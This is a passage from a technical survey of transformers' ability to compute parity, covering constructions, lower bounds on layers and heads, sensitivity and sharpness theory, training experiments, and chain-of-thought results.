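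A transformer's feed-forward part has a fixed width, so it cannot hold n such gates for every n. But a transformer applies the same weights at all n positions, and each position can do one of the comparisons.

### A two-layer construction on five bits

Chiang and Cholak used this idea to build a two-layer softmax transformer that computes parity correctly on strings of any length. Take the string 1 0 1 1 0, which contains three 1s. The model adds a special token in front of the string, at position 0, making n = 6 tokens, and gives its answer at that position. Position i carries two positional signals, the fraction i/n and a number that is +1 if i is even and −1 if i is odd.

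1. The first layer averages. One head gives all six tokens equal weight, so every position receives the share of 1s, which is 3/6. The same head also delivers 1/6, the share of special tokens, which tells each position how large a step of one is.
2. The feed-forward part finds the position whose index equals the number of 1s. Writing k for that number, position i computes (max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1))/n from the fractions it has received. The result is 1/n if i = k and zero everywhere else.
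3. The second layer reads off whether that position is odd or even. At the special token, one head favours odd positions, the other favours even ones, and the model subtracts the second result from the first.

Here are the values at the second step:

| Position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | special | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The three maxima | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
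| Result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

In the third step, suppose the favoured positions have a score of 1 and the others a score of −1. The first head gives each odd position a weight of 0.294 and the second gives it 0.040. Only position 3 holds a nonzero value, so the heads return 0.294/6 = 0.049 and 0.040/6 = 0.007. The difference of 0.042 is positive, so the answer is "odd", with a probability of 51.1%. If the last bit were also a 1, the marked position would be 4, the difference would be −0.042, and the probability of "odd" would be 48.9%.

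When n is even, the size of the difference is 2·tanh(s)/n², where s is the score of the favoured positions. One factor of 1/n comes from the marked value, which is only 1/n, and the other from the second layer, which spreads its weight over all n positions. Raising the scores hardly helps, because tanh(s) never exceeds 1. For 999 bits and s = 1, the difference is 0.0000015 and the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 50.00004%.

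Chiang and Cholak implemented the construction and found that it was always right on strings of up to 1,000 bits. As Hahn's theorem predicts, its cross-entropy still approached 1 bit per string, the same as for guessing, as the strings got longer. The construction's answer depends only on the sign of its output, which is correct even when the output is close to zero.

### What layer normalization does to the margin

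Transformers usually contain layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of each vector's entries and divides the result by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The original definition had no ε, but Chiang and Cholak knew of no implementation without one.

If ε is zero, layer normalization can turn a tiny margin into a large one. Chiang and Cholak store every number together with its negative, so the mean is always zero and subtracting it changes nothing. They then add a layer that deletes everything except the final difference and its negative. Dividing by the standard deviation gives these two numbers a fixed size, whatever their original size. In a vector of 18 numbers, they become 3 and −3. The output layer can then multiply them by a large enough constant to bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero at every length.

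This doesn't contradict Hahn's theorem, because layer normalization without ε breaks one of its assumptions. An arbitrarily small change in the difference, from just below zero to just above it, makes the output jump from −3 to 3.

With ε = 0.00001, a common setting, the margin that layer normalization restored nearly disappears again on long strings. The final layer would turn the difference of 0.042 from the five-bit example into about 2.9. It would turn the difference of 0.0000015 from 999 bits into only 0.0005, because ε is far larger than the variance there. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, layer normalization with a positive ε improved the cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy still rose towards 1 bit as the strings got longer.

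Low confidence does not by itself make a task hard to learn. Hahn's theorem also applies to deciding whether a string starts with a 1, since flipping the first bit changes the answer. Transformers learned this task easily, although those trained on strings of about 10 bits did little better than guessing on strings of 1,000. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the string's length, fixed this by keeping the weight on the first position from shrinking as the string grows.

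### Removing the unusual ingredients

The two-layer construction has features that language models lack. Its positional encoding, i/n, changes when the string gets longer. Each position also has to use the number of 1s in the whole string, which a causal mask prevents. Three later constructions remove some or all of these features.

Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, replaced i/n with an encoding that depends only on the position. The model can work out the length by averaging. If position i carries the number 2i − 1, the average over four positions is (1 + 3 + 5 + 7)/4 = 4, and over n positions it is n. A suitable choice of numbers gives any function of n in the same way. The second layer gives 1s a weight of 1 and 0s a weight of α/n, where α is 1/100, and computes

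1 / (1 + α/k − α/n).

Given the length, this number determines k, so each position can check how well its own index matches k. The third layer attends mostly to the best-matching position and reads +1 there if the index is even or −1 if it is odd. To make the softmax sharp enough, the model multiplies the scores by a number that grows with the length. The proof shows that a large enough number exists but does not bound how fast it must grow. The construction also needs every position to see the whole string, so it does not work with a causal mask.

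*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a two-layer construction for parity that works with a causal mask and needs no positional encoding apart from a special token at the start, but it uses hard attention and layer normalization with ε set to zero. The hard attention must split its weight equally between all positions tied for the highest score, because Hahn's theorem shows that no transformer whose heads each read a single position can compute parity.

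Softmax can imitate hard attention when a single position has the highest score. *The Transformer Cookbook* shows how to do this when the values are 0 or 1. If the highest score exceeds all others by at least γ, multiplying the scores by log(8N)/γ keeps the error below 1/4 for strings of up to N tokens, and the feed-forward part can then round the result. But this factor depends on N, so the maximum length must be chosen in advance.

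Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed all of these features at the cost of two more layers. In their construction, only the last token has to gather information from the others. It can see every bit even with a causal mask, and its own position tells it the length. Three layers do the main work:

1. The first weights the bits in nearly the same way as the second layer of Kozachinskiy and Steifer's construction, which gives the last token a number γ between 5 and 10 that encodes k.
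2. The second uses γ as an exponent. It gives position i a weight proportional to i^γ and averages the values i¹⁰. The result still encodes k, but now multiplied by roughly n¹⁰.
3. The third gives each position a score that is highest at i = k, where it reads +1 or −1.

The factor n¹⁰ makes the gap between the third layer's best score and the next large enough for softmax to put nearly all its weight on one position. Each score depends on the square of the difference between 1/i and 1/k. For neighbouring positions this difference is about 1/k², so its square is about 1/k⁴. Since k cannot exceed n, multiplying by n¹⁰ leaves a gap of at least about n⁶.

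This works only if the string contains at least one 1 and the 1s make up no more than a small share of it. Another layer at the bottom therefore splits the string into M strings, where M is even. Each keeps every M-th bit, starting from a different position, and replaces the others with 0s, except for one that becomes a 1 so that the string can't be all zeros. With M = 2, the string 1 0 1 1 becomes 1 0 0 1 and 1 1 1 0. Their parities are 0 and 1, and the XOR of the two is 1, the parity of the original string. The extra 1s always cancel because M is even. Separate heads compute the M parities in parallel, and the model's last feed-forward part combines them.

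| Construction | Layers | Attention | Positional encoding | Works with a causal mask | Layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | Softmax | Depends on the length | No | Optional, with ε = 0 for high confidence |
| *The Transformer Cookbook* | 2 | Hard, averaging over ties | Start token only | Yes | Required, with ε = 0 |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | Softmax | Depends on position only, no bound on size | No | None |
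| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | Softmax | Depends on position only, grows polynomially | Yes, and also without one | None |

The result in the last row proves that four layers are enough under assumptions close to those of an ordinary language model. Nobody has shown that four are necessary, so a construction with two or three layers may exist under the same conditions.

### Why one layer is not enough

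Kozachinskiy and Steifer left open whether a single layer could compute parity. Two existing methods for proving limits on one-layer transformers did not settle the question. One of them splits the string between two parties and measures how much information one must send the other. For parity, one bit is enough however long the string is, so the method gives no useful limit. Parity is easy for a recurrent network for the same reason, since the network only has to remember one bit as it reads the string.

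Kozachinskiy and colleagues settled the question by examining the form of a head's output. In a one-layer model, only attention at the last position affects the answer, and its query is the same for all strings that end in the same bit. Each earlier token adds one term to the numerator of the softmax average and one to the denominator, and both terms depend only on that token's bit. A term that equals a for a 0 and b for a 1 can be written as a + (b − a)x, where x is the bit. The numerator and denominator are therefore linear in the bits, and the head's output is a ratio of two linear functions.

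For example, if a head gives every 1 three times the weight of every 0 and takes the weighted average of the bits, it returns 3k/(n + 2k) on a string of n bits with k 1s. For the string 1 0 1 1, this is 9/10.

Because the feed-forward part has a fixed size and consists of sums and maxima, Kozachinskiy and colleagues could write the computation, including the choice of the most probable token, as one logical formula about real numbers. A theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg reduces this formula to a fixed number of polynomial inequalities in the bits, whose degree does not grow with n. A 2014 theorem of Kane limits how often the sign of such a polynomial can change when one bit flips. This bounds the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer, which is the average number of bits in a random string whose flip would change the answer, by about √n, apart from powers of log n. Parity has average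 sensitivity n, because every flip changes the answer.

The bound is nearly the best possible. A single head can compute whether more than half the bits are 1s by averaging them and comparing the result with 1/2. On most strings, no single-bit flip changes the answer, but when the numbers of 0s and 1s are almost equal, about half of the flips do. The average sensitivity of this function is roughly √n.

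The theorem holds with unlimited numerical precision and with positional encodings that depend on the string's length, so together with Chiang and Cholak's construction it shows that the minimum is two layers. The proof does not extend to the second layer, because each term in the average there may already depend on the whole string. The theorem gives little information about short strings, because the powers of log n can exceed √n at any practical length.

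### How many heads one layer would need

The impossibility proof assumes the model has a fixed size. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, points out that one layer can easily compute parity if its feed-forward part can grow with the length of the string. An attention head can compute the fraction of 1s, and a feed-forward network with one unit for each possible count can compute parity from that fraction, as in the 1986 design.

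Hsu asked how much growth is necessary. Suppose the feed-forward part is a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most p. If a layer with h heads computes the parity of n bits, then

h·p ≥ n/4.

With p = 1, the parity of 1,000 bits needs at least 250 heads. Longer vectors don't lower this minimum. For an ordinary feed-forward network with a fixed number of layers ℓ, each of width w, the product h·w^ℓ must grow almost in proportion to n, unless the margin between the two answers is extremely small.

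In September 2026, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye found in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that a single attention layer without a feed-forward part needs exactly n heads to compute the parity of n bits. Each attention layer in the original transformer has eight heads, so without the feed-forward part it could compute the parity of at most eight bits.

Their proof that fewer heads fail takes only a few lines. For one head and two bits, the answer depends on the sign of a sum F(x₁, x₂) = r + u(x₁) + v(x₂), because every token contributes separately and the bottom of the average is always positive. Whatever r, u and v are,

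F(0,0) − F(0,1) − F(1,0) + F(1,1) = 0.

To compute parity, F must be at least zero for the strings 00 and 11 and negative for 01 and 10, which would make the left side positive. With more heads, multiplying out the denominators gives terms that are each a product of one factor per head, and each factor depends on at most one bit. If there are more bits than heads, every term leaves out some bit, so the terms cancel in the same way.

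Rajaraman and colleagues show that n heads are enough by using a sum of ratios, which can change sign many times. For two bits, one head can contribute (k + 4.75)/(k + 1) and the other −8.75/(k + 2), where k is again the number of 1s. The total is 0.375, −0.042 and 0.063 for k = 0, 1 and 2, so it is negative only when k is odd. Each additional head allows one more sign change.

Longer vectors and more precise numbers can't make up for having too few heads. Such a layer still needs far fewer heads for parity than for almost all other yes-or-no functions of n bits, where the number required grows nearly as fast as 2ⁿ.

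*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) gives the same count of n heads. It describes a result by Hsu and Xu that connects this count to Minsky and Papert's work on perceptrons. If a polynomial of degree D is applied to the output of the heads, the number of heads times D must be at least the smallest degree of any polynomial whose sign gives the right answer. Minsky and Papert's argument shows that this degree is n for parity.

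### What an existence proof leaves out

All four constructions that work at every length assume exact arithmetic. Chiang and Cholak's transformer has to distinguish a share of k/n from one of (k + 1)/n. In the common 16-bit format, numbers between 1/2 and 1 come in steps of 1/2,048, so beyond 2,048 tokens some neighbouring counts round to the same share, and the model cannot give the right parity for both.

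The four-layer construction needs larger numbers. Its positional encoding includes i¹⁰, which exceeds the largest number in that 16-bit format, 65,504, at position 4. A 32-bit number is large enough for strings of 1,000 tokens but keeps only about seven significant digits. The number that encodes a count k differs from the number for a neighbouring count by a fraction smaller than 1/k², so counts in the thousands need more than seven digits. Kozachinskiy and colleagues consider polynomial growth slow enough for inputs of practical size. That may be true with 64-bit numbers, but language models do not usually use them.

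Size is less of a problem. Chiang and Cholak's model needs only two heads per layer and nine numbers per vector, or 18 with layer normalization. The four-layer model also has a fixed size, but the proof does not give that size. The number of heads depends on M, the number of parts the model splits the string into, and M depends on a constant that the proof shows to exist without calculating it.

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same numbers of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as their two-layer solution, but with longer vectors. None learned parity, and many other settings failed too.

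They then varied the single weight in their working solution that computes the share of ones, whose correct value is 1. Even small changes made the accuracy and the cross-entropy swing up and down. If a string contains 500 ones, a weight of 1.002 makes the model look for position 501 instead of 500, which gives the opposite answer. At 1.001, it lands halfway between the two positions, and the evidence for the two answers cancels. The slope of the error near the solution therefore gives training little guidance.

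Altabaa and colleagues similarly argue that hard-attention theories correctly predict transformers' failure on parity, but for the wrong reason. A four-layer softmax transformer can easily compute eight-bit parity, so when their models failed to fit even the training examples at that length, the obstacle was training.

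## Why training rarely finds a parity solution

Other parity solutions share the fragility of Chiang and Cholak's hand-built one. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that if a transformer with bounded weights computes parity on long enough strings, almost any small random change to its weights ruins the result, because parity depends on every bit.

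### Sensitivity to single bits

The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function f on strings of n bits is

as_n(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σₓ (number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x⊕i))

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ strings x, and x⊕i is x with its i-th bit flipped.

On nine bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 9, because every flip changes the answer. Majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are 1s, depends on single bits only when the vote is close. Of the 512 strings, 126 have four 1s and 126 have five. In a string with five 1s, flipping any of them changes the answer, and in a string with four 1s, flipping any of the five 0s does. The other 260 strings keep their answer whichever bit flips. The average is therefore 252 × 5 / 512, or about 2.46. The gap widens with length:

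| Function | 9 bits | 99 bits | 999 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Majority | 2.46 | 7.96 | 25.2 |
| Value of the first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Kozachinskiy and colleagues used this measure to show that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity. Deeper transformers can be sensitive enough, but Hahn and Rofin showed that small changes to their weights can destroy that sensitivity.

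### Why sensitive transformers are fragile

An attention head averages over many positions, so flipping one bit usually changes its output only slightly. Hahn's earlier bound on this change is weak when the match scores are large. Hahn and Rofin proved that, in the first layer, the size of the scores hardly matters on nearly all random strings. For example, a head can give every 1 a very large score, but a long random string contains many 1s, so its attention weight is split among them and no single flip has much effect.

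A transformer that computes parity therefore has to magnify tiny differences. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalization, which divides each vector by its standard deviation. Hahn and Rofin proved that

C · E[B²] ≥ as_n(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

Here C grows with the size of the weights and embeddings, H is the number of heads per layer, and E[B²] is the average, over random strings, of the squared magnification from layer normalization across all layers. For parity, the first term on the right is √(n/log n), which is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000, so longer strings require larger weights, more magnification or both. For majority, the same term shrinks slowly as the strings get longer.

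Layer normalization magnifies a vector strongly only if its entries are nearly equal, and a small random change makes them unequal. Suppose the last layer produces the vector (0.0001, −0.0001) for odd strings and (−0.0001, 0.0001) for even ones. Without the stabilizing constant ε, normalization turns these into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are easy to tell apart. Adding 0.01 to the first entry changes the vectors to (0.0101, −0.0001) and (0.0099, 0.0001). Normalization turns both into (1, −1), so the model gives every string the same answer.

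To measure fragility, Hahn and Rofin shift all the weights except the positional encodings by a random vector of length ρ, and average the squared change in the model's output. They call this sharpness, because a large value means that the error rises steeply around the solution. For a model that outputs +1 or −1, they proved that on long strings

sharpness ≥ as_n(f)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the width)

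however small ρ is, provided that the width is more than 12 times the number of layers. Llama 7B, an open language model, easily meets this condition with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. For parity, the right-hand side is almost 1. That is the error of a model that outputs 0 for every string, halfway between the two answers. For majority, as_n(f)/n goes to zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a sharp minimum.

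The theorem takes the limit of long strings before the limit of small ρ. At any fixed length, a small enough change does no harm, so the theorem gives no figure for strings of 8 or 30 bits. It also assumes that C stays bounded, which excludes the four-layer construction of Kozachinskiy and colleagues because its positional encodings grow with string length.

Even if training came very near a solution that works at every length, the small remaining error in the weights would typically cause failure on long enough strings.

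Hahn and Rofin also point out that parity can be built from two steps that transformers easily learn, taking a majority and comparing positions. For each 1 in a string, we can check whether more than half of all the 1s have appeared by then, counting the current one. The number of 1s is odd exactly when the answer is yes for more than half of them. With three 1s, the answers are no, yes, yes, so the number is odd. With four, they are no, no, yes, yes, which is not a majority, so the number is even. Transformers don't easily learn the combination. Each majority vote contributes an average sensitivity of about √n, and nesting one inside the other gives n.

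### Sharpness in trained models

To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers with two layers, two heads and a width of 128 on strings of 4 to 30 bits. They trained each model on strings of a single length to give one answer per string, with ten runs for each length. They discarded the runs that did not fit the task, then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights of the rest. Sharpness rose by 0.05 per additional bit for parity, 0.0018 for majority and 0.00006 for the value of the first bit. At about 30 bits, sharpness for parity was already close to the theorem's limit of 1. Training parity models on much longer strings was not feasible.

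The surviving models had done more than memorize answers. Training for 10,000 steps of 1,024 strings each covers at most about 10 million strings, less than 1% of all 30-bit strings.

On strings of 25 bits, the error dropped suddenly during training, and sharpness jumped at the same time. Sharpness then fell with further training, but after 100,000 steps it was still well above the values for the less sensitive functions. We would expect this if fitting parity means finding a narrow valley in the error.

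In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin tested how transformers fill gaps in their training data. They generated random yes-or-no functions on ten bits, trained models on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings, and had them label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and new models trained on the completed functions had flatter minima than models trained on the originals. A transformer that has seen only part of the parity table would therefore tend to complete it with a function less sensitive than parity.

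The theory covers only functions of bits with a single answer, on uniformly random strings, in transformers without a causal mask. It describes the region around a solution, not the path that training takes, so training may still reach a narrow valley, as it did in Hahn and Rofin's own models at up to 30 bits.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, on long enough strings, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some input whose answer stays the same whichever single bit is flipped. Parity has no such input, so such a transformer almost surely fails at parity. But reporting the first bit has no such input either, and transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths, so the rarity of solutions among random weights can't by itself make a task hard to learn.

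### Counting the 1s and looking up the answer

Models that fit parity on short strings may settle on a shortcut. Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning And Natural Language Length Extrapolation*, describe it as naive summation, in which the model adds up the bits and outputs the answer that goes with the total. A 40-bit string has only 41 possible totals, so the model can learn 41 answers instead of one for each of more than a trillion strings, but it has no answer for a total it never saw in training.

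The shortcut also gets harder to learn as strings grow. Attention supplies the share of 1s, and the feed-forward part must turn it into an answer that alternates between even and odd at every step of 1/n. If half the bits are 1s, a relative error of 5% in the share shifts the implied count of a 20-bit string halfway to the next total. At 1,000 bits, an error of 0.1% does the same. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that this rapid alternation makes the error surface curve more sharply, which ties the shortcut to the narrow minima.

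Chi and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 40 bits, then changed the share of 1s in the test strings. These are the accuracies, averaged over three runs:

| Probability that a bit is 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of 40 bits | 98.4% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 97.8% | 77.2% |
| Strings of 41 to 500 bits | 50.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 50.0% |

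The first row fits the shortcut well. Strings with 90% 1s have about 36 of them, and fewer than one in ten million random 40-bit strings has that many. Strings with 10% 1s have about four, which is common among the shorter training strings. The model did much better on the strings with the familiar total, although a correct method would work equally well on both.

The second row shows that unseen totals can't be the whole explanation. Strings of up to 200 bits with 10% 1s usually have about 20 1s or fewer, and the model had seen those totals many times. If it were looking up totals, it would get many of these strings right, but its accuracy was 50.1%. The model probably had only the share of 1s. Ten 1s in 100 bits give the same share as four in 40, so it must combine the share with the length to get the total, and it had learned to do so only for lengths it had seen in training. This agrees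 with the finding of Ebrahimi and colleagues that transformers learn a separate solution for each length.

Chi and colleagues also built RegularGPT, a transformer that can't add up all the bits at once. In its simplest version, each position in a layer combines two partial results, and the next layer combines pairs of those. For 1, 0, 1, 1, the first layer computes 1 XOR 0 = 1 and 1 XOR 1 = 0, and the second computes 1 XOR 0 = 1. Every layer uses the same weights, so the model can run more layers on longer strings, and nine are enough for 500 bits.

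After training on strings of up to 40 bits, this version scored 100% on strings of 41 to 500 bits in all three runs. An ordinary transformer scored 52.3% in its best run. When each position combined three partial results instead of two, the best run still scored 100%, but the average fell to 88.7%.

The result shows that training can find a general method for parity when the architecture steers it towards one. The shortcut may not be the only reason ordinary transformers fail, though, because RegularGPT also differs from them in having more layers for longer strings.

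### Seven theories and one failure

The theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared disagree about parity:

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head reads a single earlier position | Hard | It can't express counting in cycles, such as odd and even |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed depth | Hard | These circuits can't compute parity at polynomial size |
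| TC⁰ | The same circuits with threshold gates added | Easy | Threshold gates can compare counts |
| C-RASP | Programs in which attention can only count earlier positions | Hard | It has counts, but no test for whether a count is odd |
| MPC | Machines that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds | Easy | They can combine the parities of separate parts |
| BAPO | The start of a text passes a short summary and a few tokens to the rest | Easy | One bit is enough as a summary |
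| Sensitivity | Hahn and Rofin's account of learning | Hard | Average sensitivity grows in proportion to length |

Parity was hard in all three of Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, so four predictions were right. The prediction from BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracles) was wrong because that theory judges a task by how much information has to pass from one part of the text to the next. Parity needs only one bit, so it looks trivial by that measure.

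The star-free and AC⁰ criteria predict parity correctly because they assume hard attention, but the same assumption makes them wrong about majority. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real mechanism for parity, though the sensitivity criterion matched their results at the training lengths on only six of the nine tasks it covers.

The most striking result is still the failure to fit even eight-bit strings. Each model had about three million weights and processed 524,288 examples during training, which included each of the 256 possible strings, with its correct answer, about 2,000 times. Yet the five models with the largest training set did little better than chance on their own training examples.

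It is less clear that sensitivity explains a failure at eight bits. Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns very long strings, and their smaller models learned parity on eight-bit strings.

In the test on longer strings, none of the 27 combinations of positional encoding and model size produced a model that computed parity at every length up to 256. The models ranged from two layers of width 64 to eight layers of width 256. Each combination had five training runs of 1,120 steps on 8,192 strings. Removing the causal mask made little difference to most tasks.

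Large language models did no better in a single pass. Five failed at 128 bits with reasoning switched off: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. As inputs grew, such models reliably solved only the tasks in the suite that amount to spotting a single item, such as checking a string for a 0.

In a discussion titled *how well can the gpt architecture solve the parity task*, a user reported trying GPT-3 with spaces between the digits. The model generally gave 0 and 1 about equal probability, and it usually continued by copying the previous line.

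### Parity over a few positions

Altabaa and colleagues also tested parity over two or three fixed positions. In one set of 16-bit strings, for example, the answer was the XOR of the bits at positions 6 and 11, counting from 0. Nothing in the string marked these positions, so the model had to learn them from the answers. The average sensitivity of these tasks is only 2 or 3 regardless of string length, so the sensitivity theory predicts no difficulty.

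The models learned the task, though not reliably. At each length of 64 and above, at most one of 25 runs succeeded. When the positions always lay among the first 20, some models trained on strings of up to 32 bits also worked on strings of 256 bits, because the extra bits have no effect on the answer.

Besides low sensitivity, another obstacle is that parity gives no partial credit. Suppose the answer is the XOR of bits 6 and 11, and a model has found bit 6 but pairs it with bit 10. Its answer is right only when bits 10 and 11 agree, which happens in half of all strings, so finding one of the two positions is no better than guessing. A 256-bit string has 32,640 possible pairs of positions and about 2.8 million possible triples.

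A real network does not try one exact pair at a time, so its training signal is weak rather than absent. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* proves that any gradient-based method with finite precision needs a substantial number of steps to learn parity over k bits without labels for intermediate results. The online essay *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* illustrates how faint the signal can be with an imaginary box that tells you whether you are getting warmer or colder. The box tells the truth with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and otherwise answers at random.

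The lack of partial credit may also explain a failure that the sensitivity theory did not predict. In a third version of the task, the string ends with two or three position numbers, and the model has to report the XOR of the bits at those positions. The models did not learn this, although they could look up a single symbol by its position at every length up to 256.

When the answer was the AND of the bits instead of the XOR, the models learned the task, with the maximum string length ranging from 16 to 64 bits. With two positions and equally common answers, a model that fetches only one bit is right about 79% of the time on AND and 50% of the time on XOR.

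Partial credit also makes counting an attractive shortcut for parity over the whole string. A model that has the total number of 1s doesn't need to search for the relevant positions and only has to learn which totals are odd.

### Why some models fit short parity and others do not

The results on short strings appear to conflict. Altabaa and colleagues' models failed at eight bits, Hahn and Rofin's fit parity at up to 30, and Chi and colleagues' got 99.6% of 40-bit strings right. The first two studies are the easiest to compare because each of their models trained on a single length:

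| | Altabaa and colleagues | Hahn and Rofin |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and width | 4 layers, 256 | 2 layers, 128 |
| Causal mask | Yes | No |
| Positional encoding | Rotary | Learned for each position |
| Training steps | 2,048 | 10,000 |
| Strings per step | 256 | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Weight decay | None | 0.1 |
| Error measure | Cross-entropy | Squared error |

Model size can't be the main cause of the different results, because the smaller model succeeded. A shortage of data can't be the main cause at eight bits, because a training set of 65,536 examples contains essentially all 256 strings. Both studies gave the model one label per string, so extra supervision doesn't explain the difference either. The causal mask probably matters little, because the last token can read the whole string with or without it.

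The amount of training is a more likely cause. Hahn and Rofin's models processed about 10 million strings, roughly 20 times as many as those of Altabaa and colleagues. The error on parity drops suddenly after a long plateau, so a run that stops too early appears to have learned nothing. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, may also matter, because large changes can overshoot a narrow region of low error. Altabaa and colleagues used a rate more than three times as high as Hahn and Rofin's and never lowered it.

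The studies also selected their runs differently, which affects the comparison. Hahn and Rofin discarded failed runs because they wanted to measure models that compute parity, so their results show that training can find a solution on short strings, not that it usually does. Altabaa and colleagues counted a length as solved if even one run passed, so failed runs lowering an average cannot explain their negative result. Their result does depend on the one training recipe they used for every task.

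Models that train on a mixture of lengths face a harder version of the task, but some still fit it. The transformer that Veličković and colleagues tracked improved fairly steadily on new strings of its training lengths, but not on 128-bit strings. Chi and colleagues' transformers were almost perfect at 40 bits but guessed on longer strings. When Delétang and colleagues trained for up to 10 million steps, accuracy on longer strings stayed near 50%. More training may therefore remove the failure at eight bits, but these studies give no evidence that it would make an ordinary transformer's single answer correct at new lengths.

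More informative labels may help where longer training does not. Altabaa and colleagues saw this on another task, in which the model reads a list of connections between points and must say whether a particular one is in the list. With a label only for the final answer, the models failed even on the smallest lists. The researchers then put the question before the list and added a label after each connection, saying whether it was the one asked about. With these changes, the same architecture solved the task at five of the six sizes, and its best run at the remaining size had a normalized accuracy of 87%.

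## Parity with intermediate results written down

A transformer that can't report the parity of a long string in one answer can work it out in steps if it writes down the running parity after each bit. Each partial answer becomes a token in the context buffer, and the model reads it back to compute the next one. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the steps are:

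| Step | Previous answer | New bit | Answer the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Writing down the intermediate results turns one function of n bits into n functions of at most two bits each, so the average sensitivity falls from n to at most 2. This removes the obstacle that Hahn and Rofin described. They also found that the solutions are much less sharp when the model writes its steps.

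The context buffer now serves as the model's state, like the state of a recurrent network, but it wastes memory. For 1,000 bits, the decoder of Vaswani and colleagues would store about six million extra numbers to carry one bit from step to step. The model also has to write the intermediate results one after another, so it loses the transformer's advantage of processing all positions at once.

### Learning from labelled steps

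*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, by Kim and Suzuki (2024), proves how much labels for the intermediate results can speed up training. The task is to compute the parity of k bits at unknown positions in a string of d bits, where k is a power of two. Kim and Suzuki split it into a tree of XORs. If k is 8, the model writes four tokens that each give the XOR of two of the eight bits, then two that combine those results in pairs, and then one that gives the answer.

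The transformer has one layer and one attention head, and it represents bits as 1 and −1. If the head splits its weight equally between two positions, the average is 1 or −1 when the two bits agree and 0 when they differ. A fixed feed-forward function turns these averages into the XOR. The model therefore only has to learn which two positions to read at each step.

Kim and Suzuki proved that with teacher forcing, one gradient update is enough to learn any such parity, given somewhat more than d² training strings and a large enough d. At the start, the head gives every earlier position equal weight. The gradient compares the label of each written token with the product of every pair of earlier tokens. The correct pair's product matches the label on every training string, while any other pair's matches only about half the time, so its agreements and disagreements nearly cancel. With 10,000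 strings, the correct pair contributes 10,000 to the sum and a wrong pair a few hundred at most. One large update then puts almost all of the head's weight on the two correct positions.

The labels help because they turn a search for a large set of bits into several searches for pairs. A 64-bit string has about 4.4 billion sets of eight positions but only 2,016 pairs.

Without teacher forcing, the model trains on a chain it generated itself. The early tokens are useless at first, later steps build on them, and the errors drown out the gradient from the correct pairs. Kim and Suzuki solve this by checking each generated token's outputs on extra random strings without labels. An untrained step averages many random bits and gets roughly 0, so it outputs about −1 for every string, whereas a real parity would be 1 for half of them. If a token's outputs on the extra strings are nearly all −1, a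 filter sets everything that depends on it to zero, so the later steps do not change yet.

The model then learns the tree from the bottom up, one level per update. Three updates are enough for eight bits, and log₂k for k bits. The proof needs two other changes, which restrict each level to reading the levels below it and make the weights whole numbers after every update.

The check replaces the correct inputs that teacher forcing supplies, but training still needs the correct labels because the objective compares every written token with its true value.

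Neither theorem fully covers ordinary parity. The model learns a separate position for each written token, so it has no weights for strings longer than those in training. The task in the theorems is also hard because the relevant subset of bits is hidden. In parity over the whole string, every bit matters, so these proofs don't explain why that task is hard or why written steps make it easier.

### How many steps parity needs

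Writing one answer per bit is slow, but Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that these transformers need a chain of thought of length Ω(N) to compute parity on N bits. This means that the longest chain among the N-bit strings must grow at least in proportion to N.

The theorem assumes hard attention, a causal mask, and a number of layers and heads that doesn't depend on N. It otherwise allows a different transformer for each length, with vectors of any width, any positional encoding and any feed-forward function. The vocabulary may also grow with N, so a single written token could stand for a whole block of bits.

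The proof extends Hahn's method of fixing some input bits:

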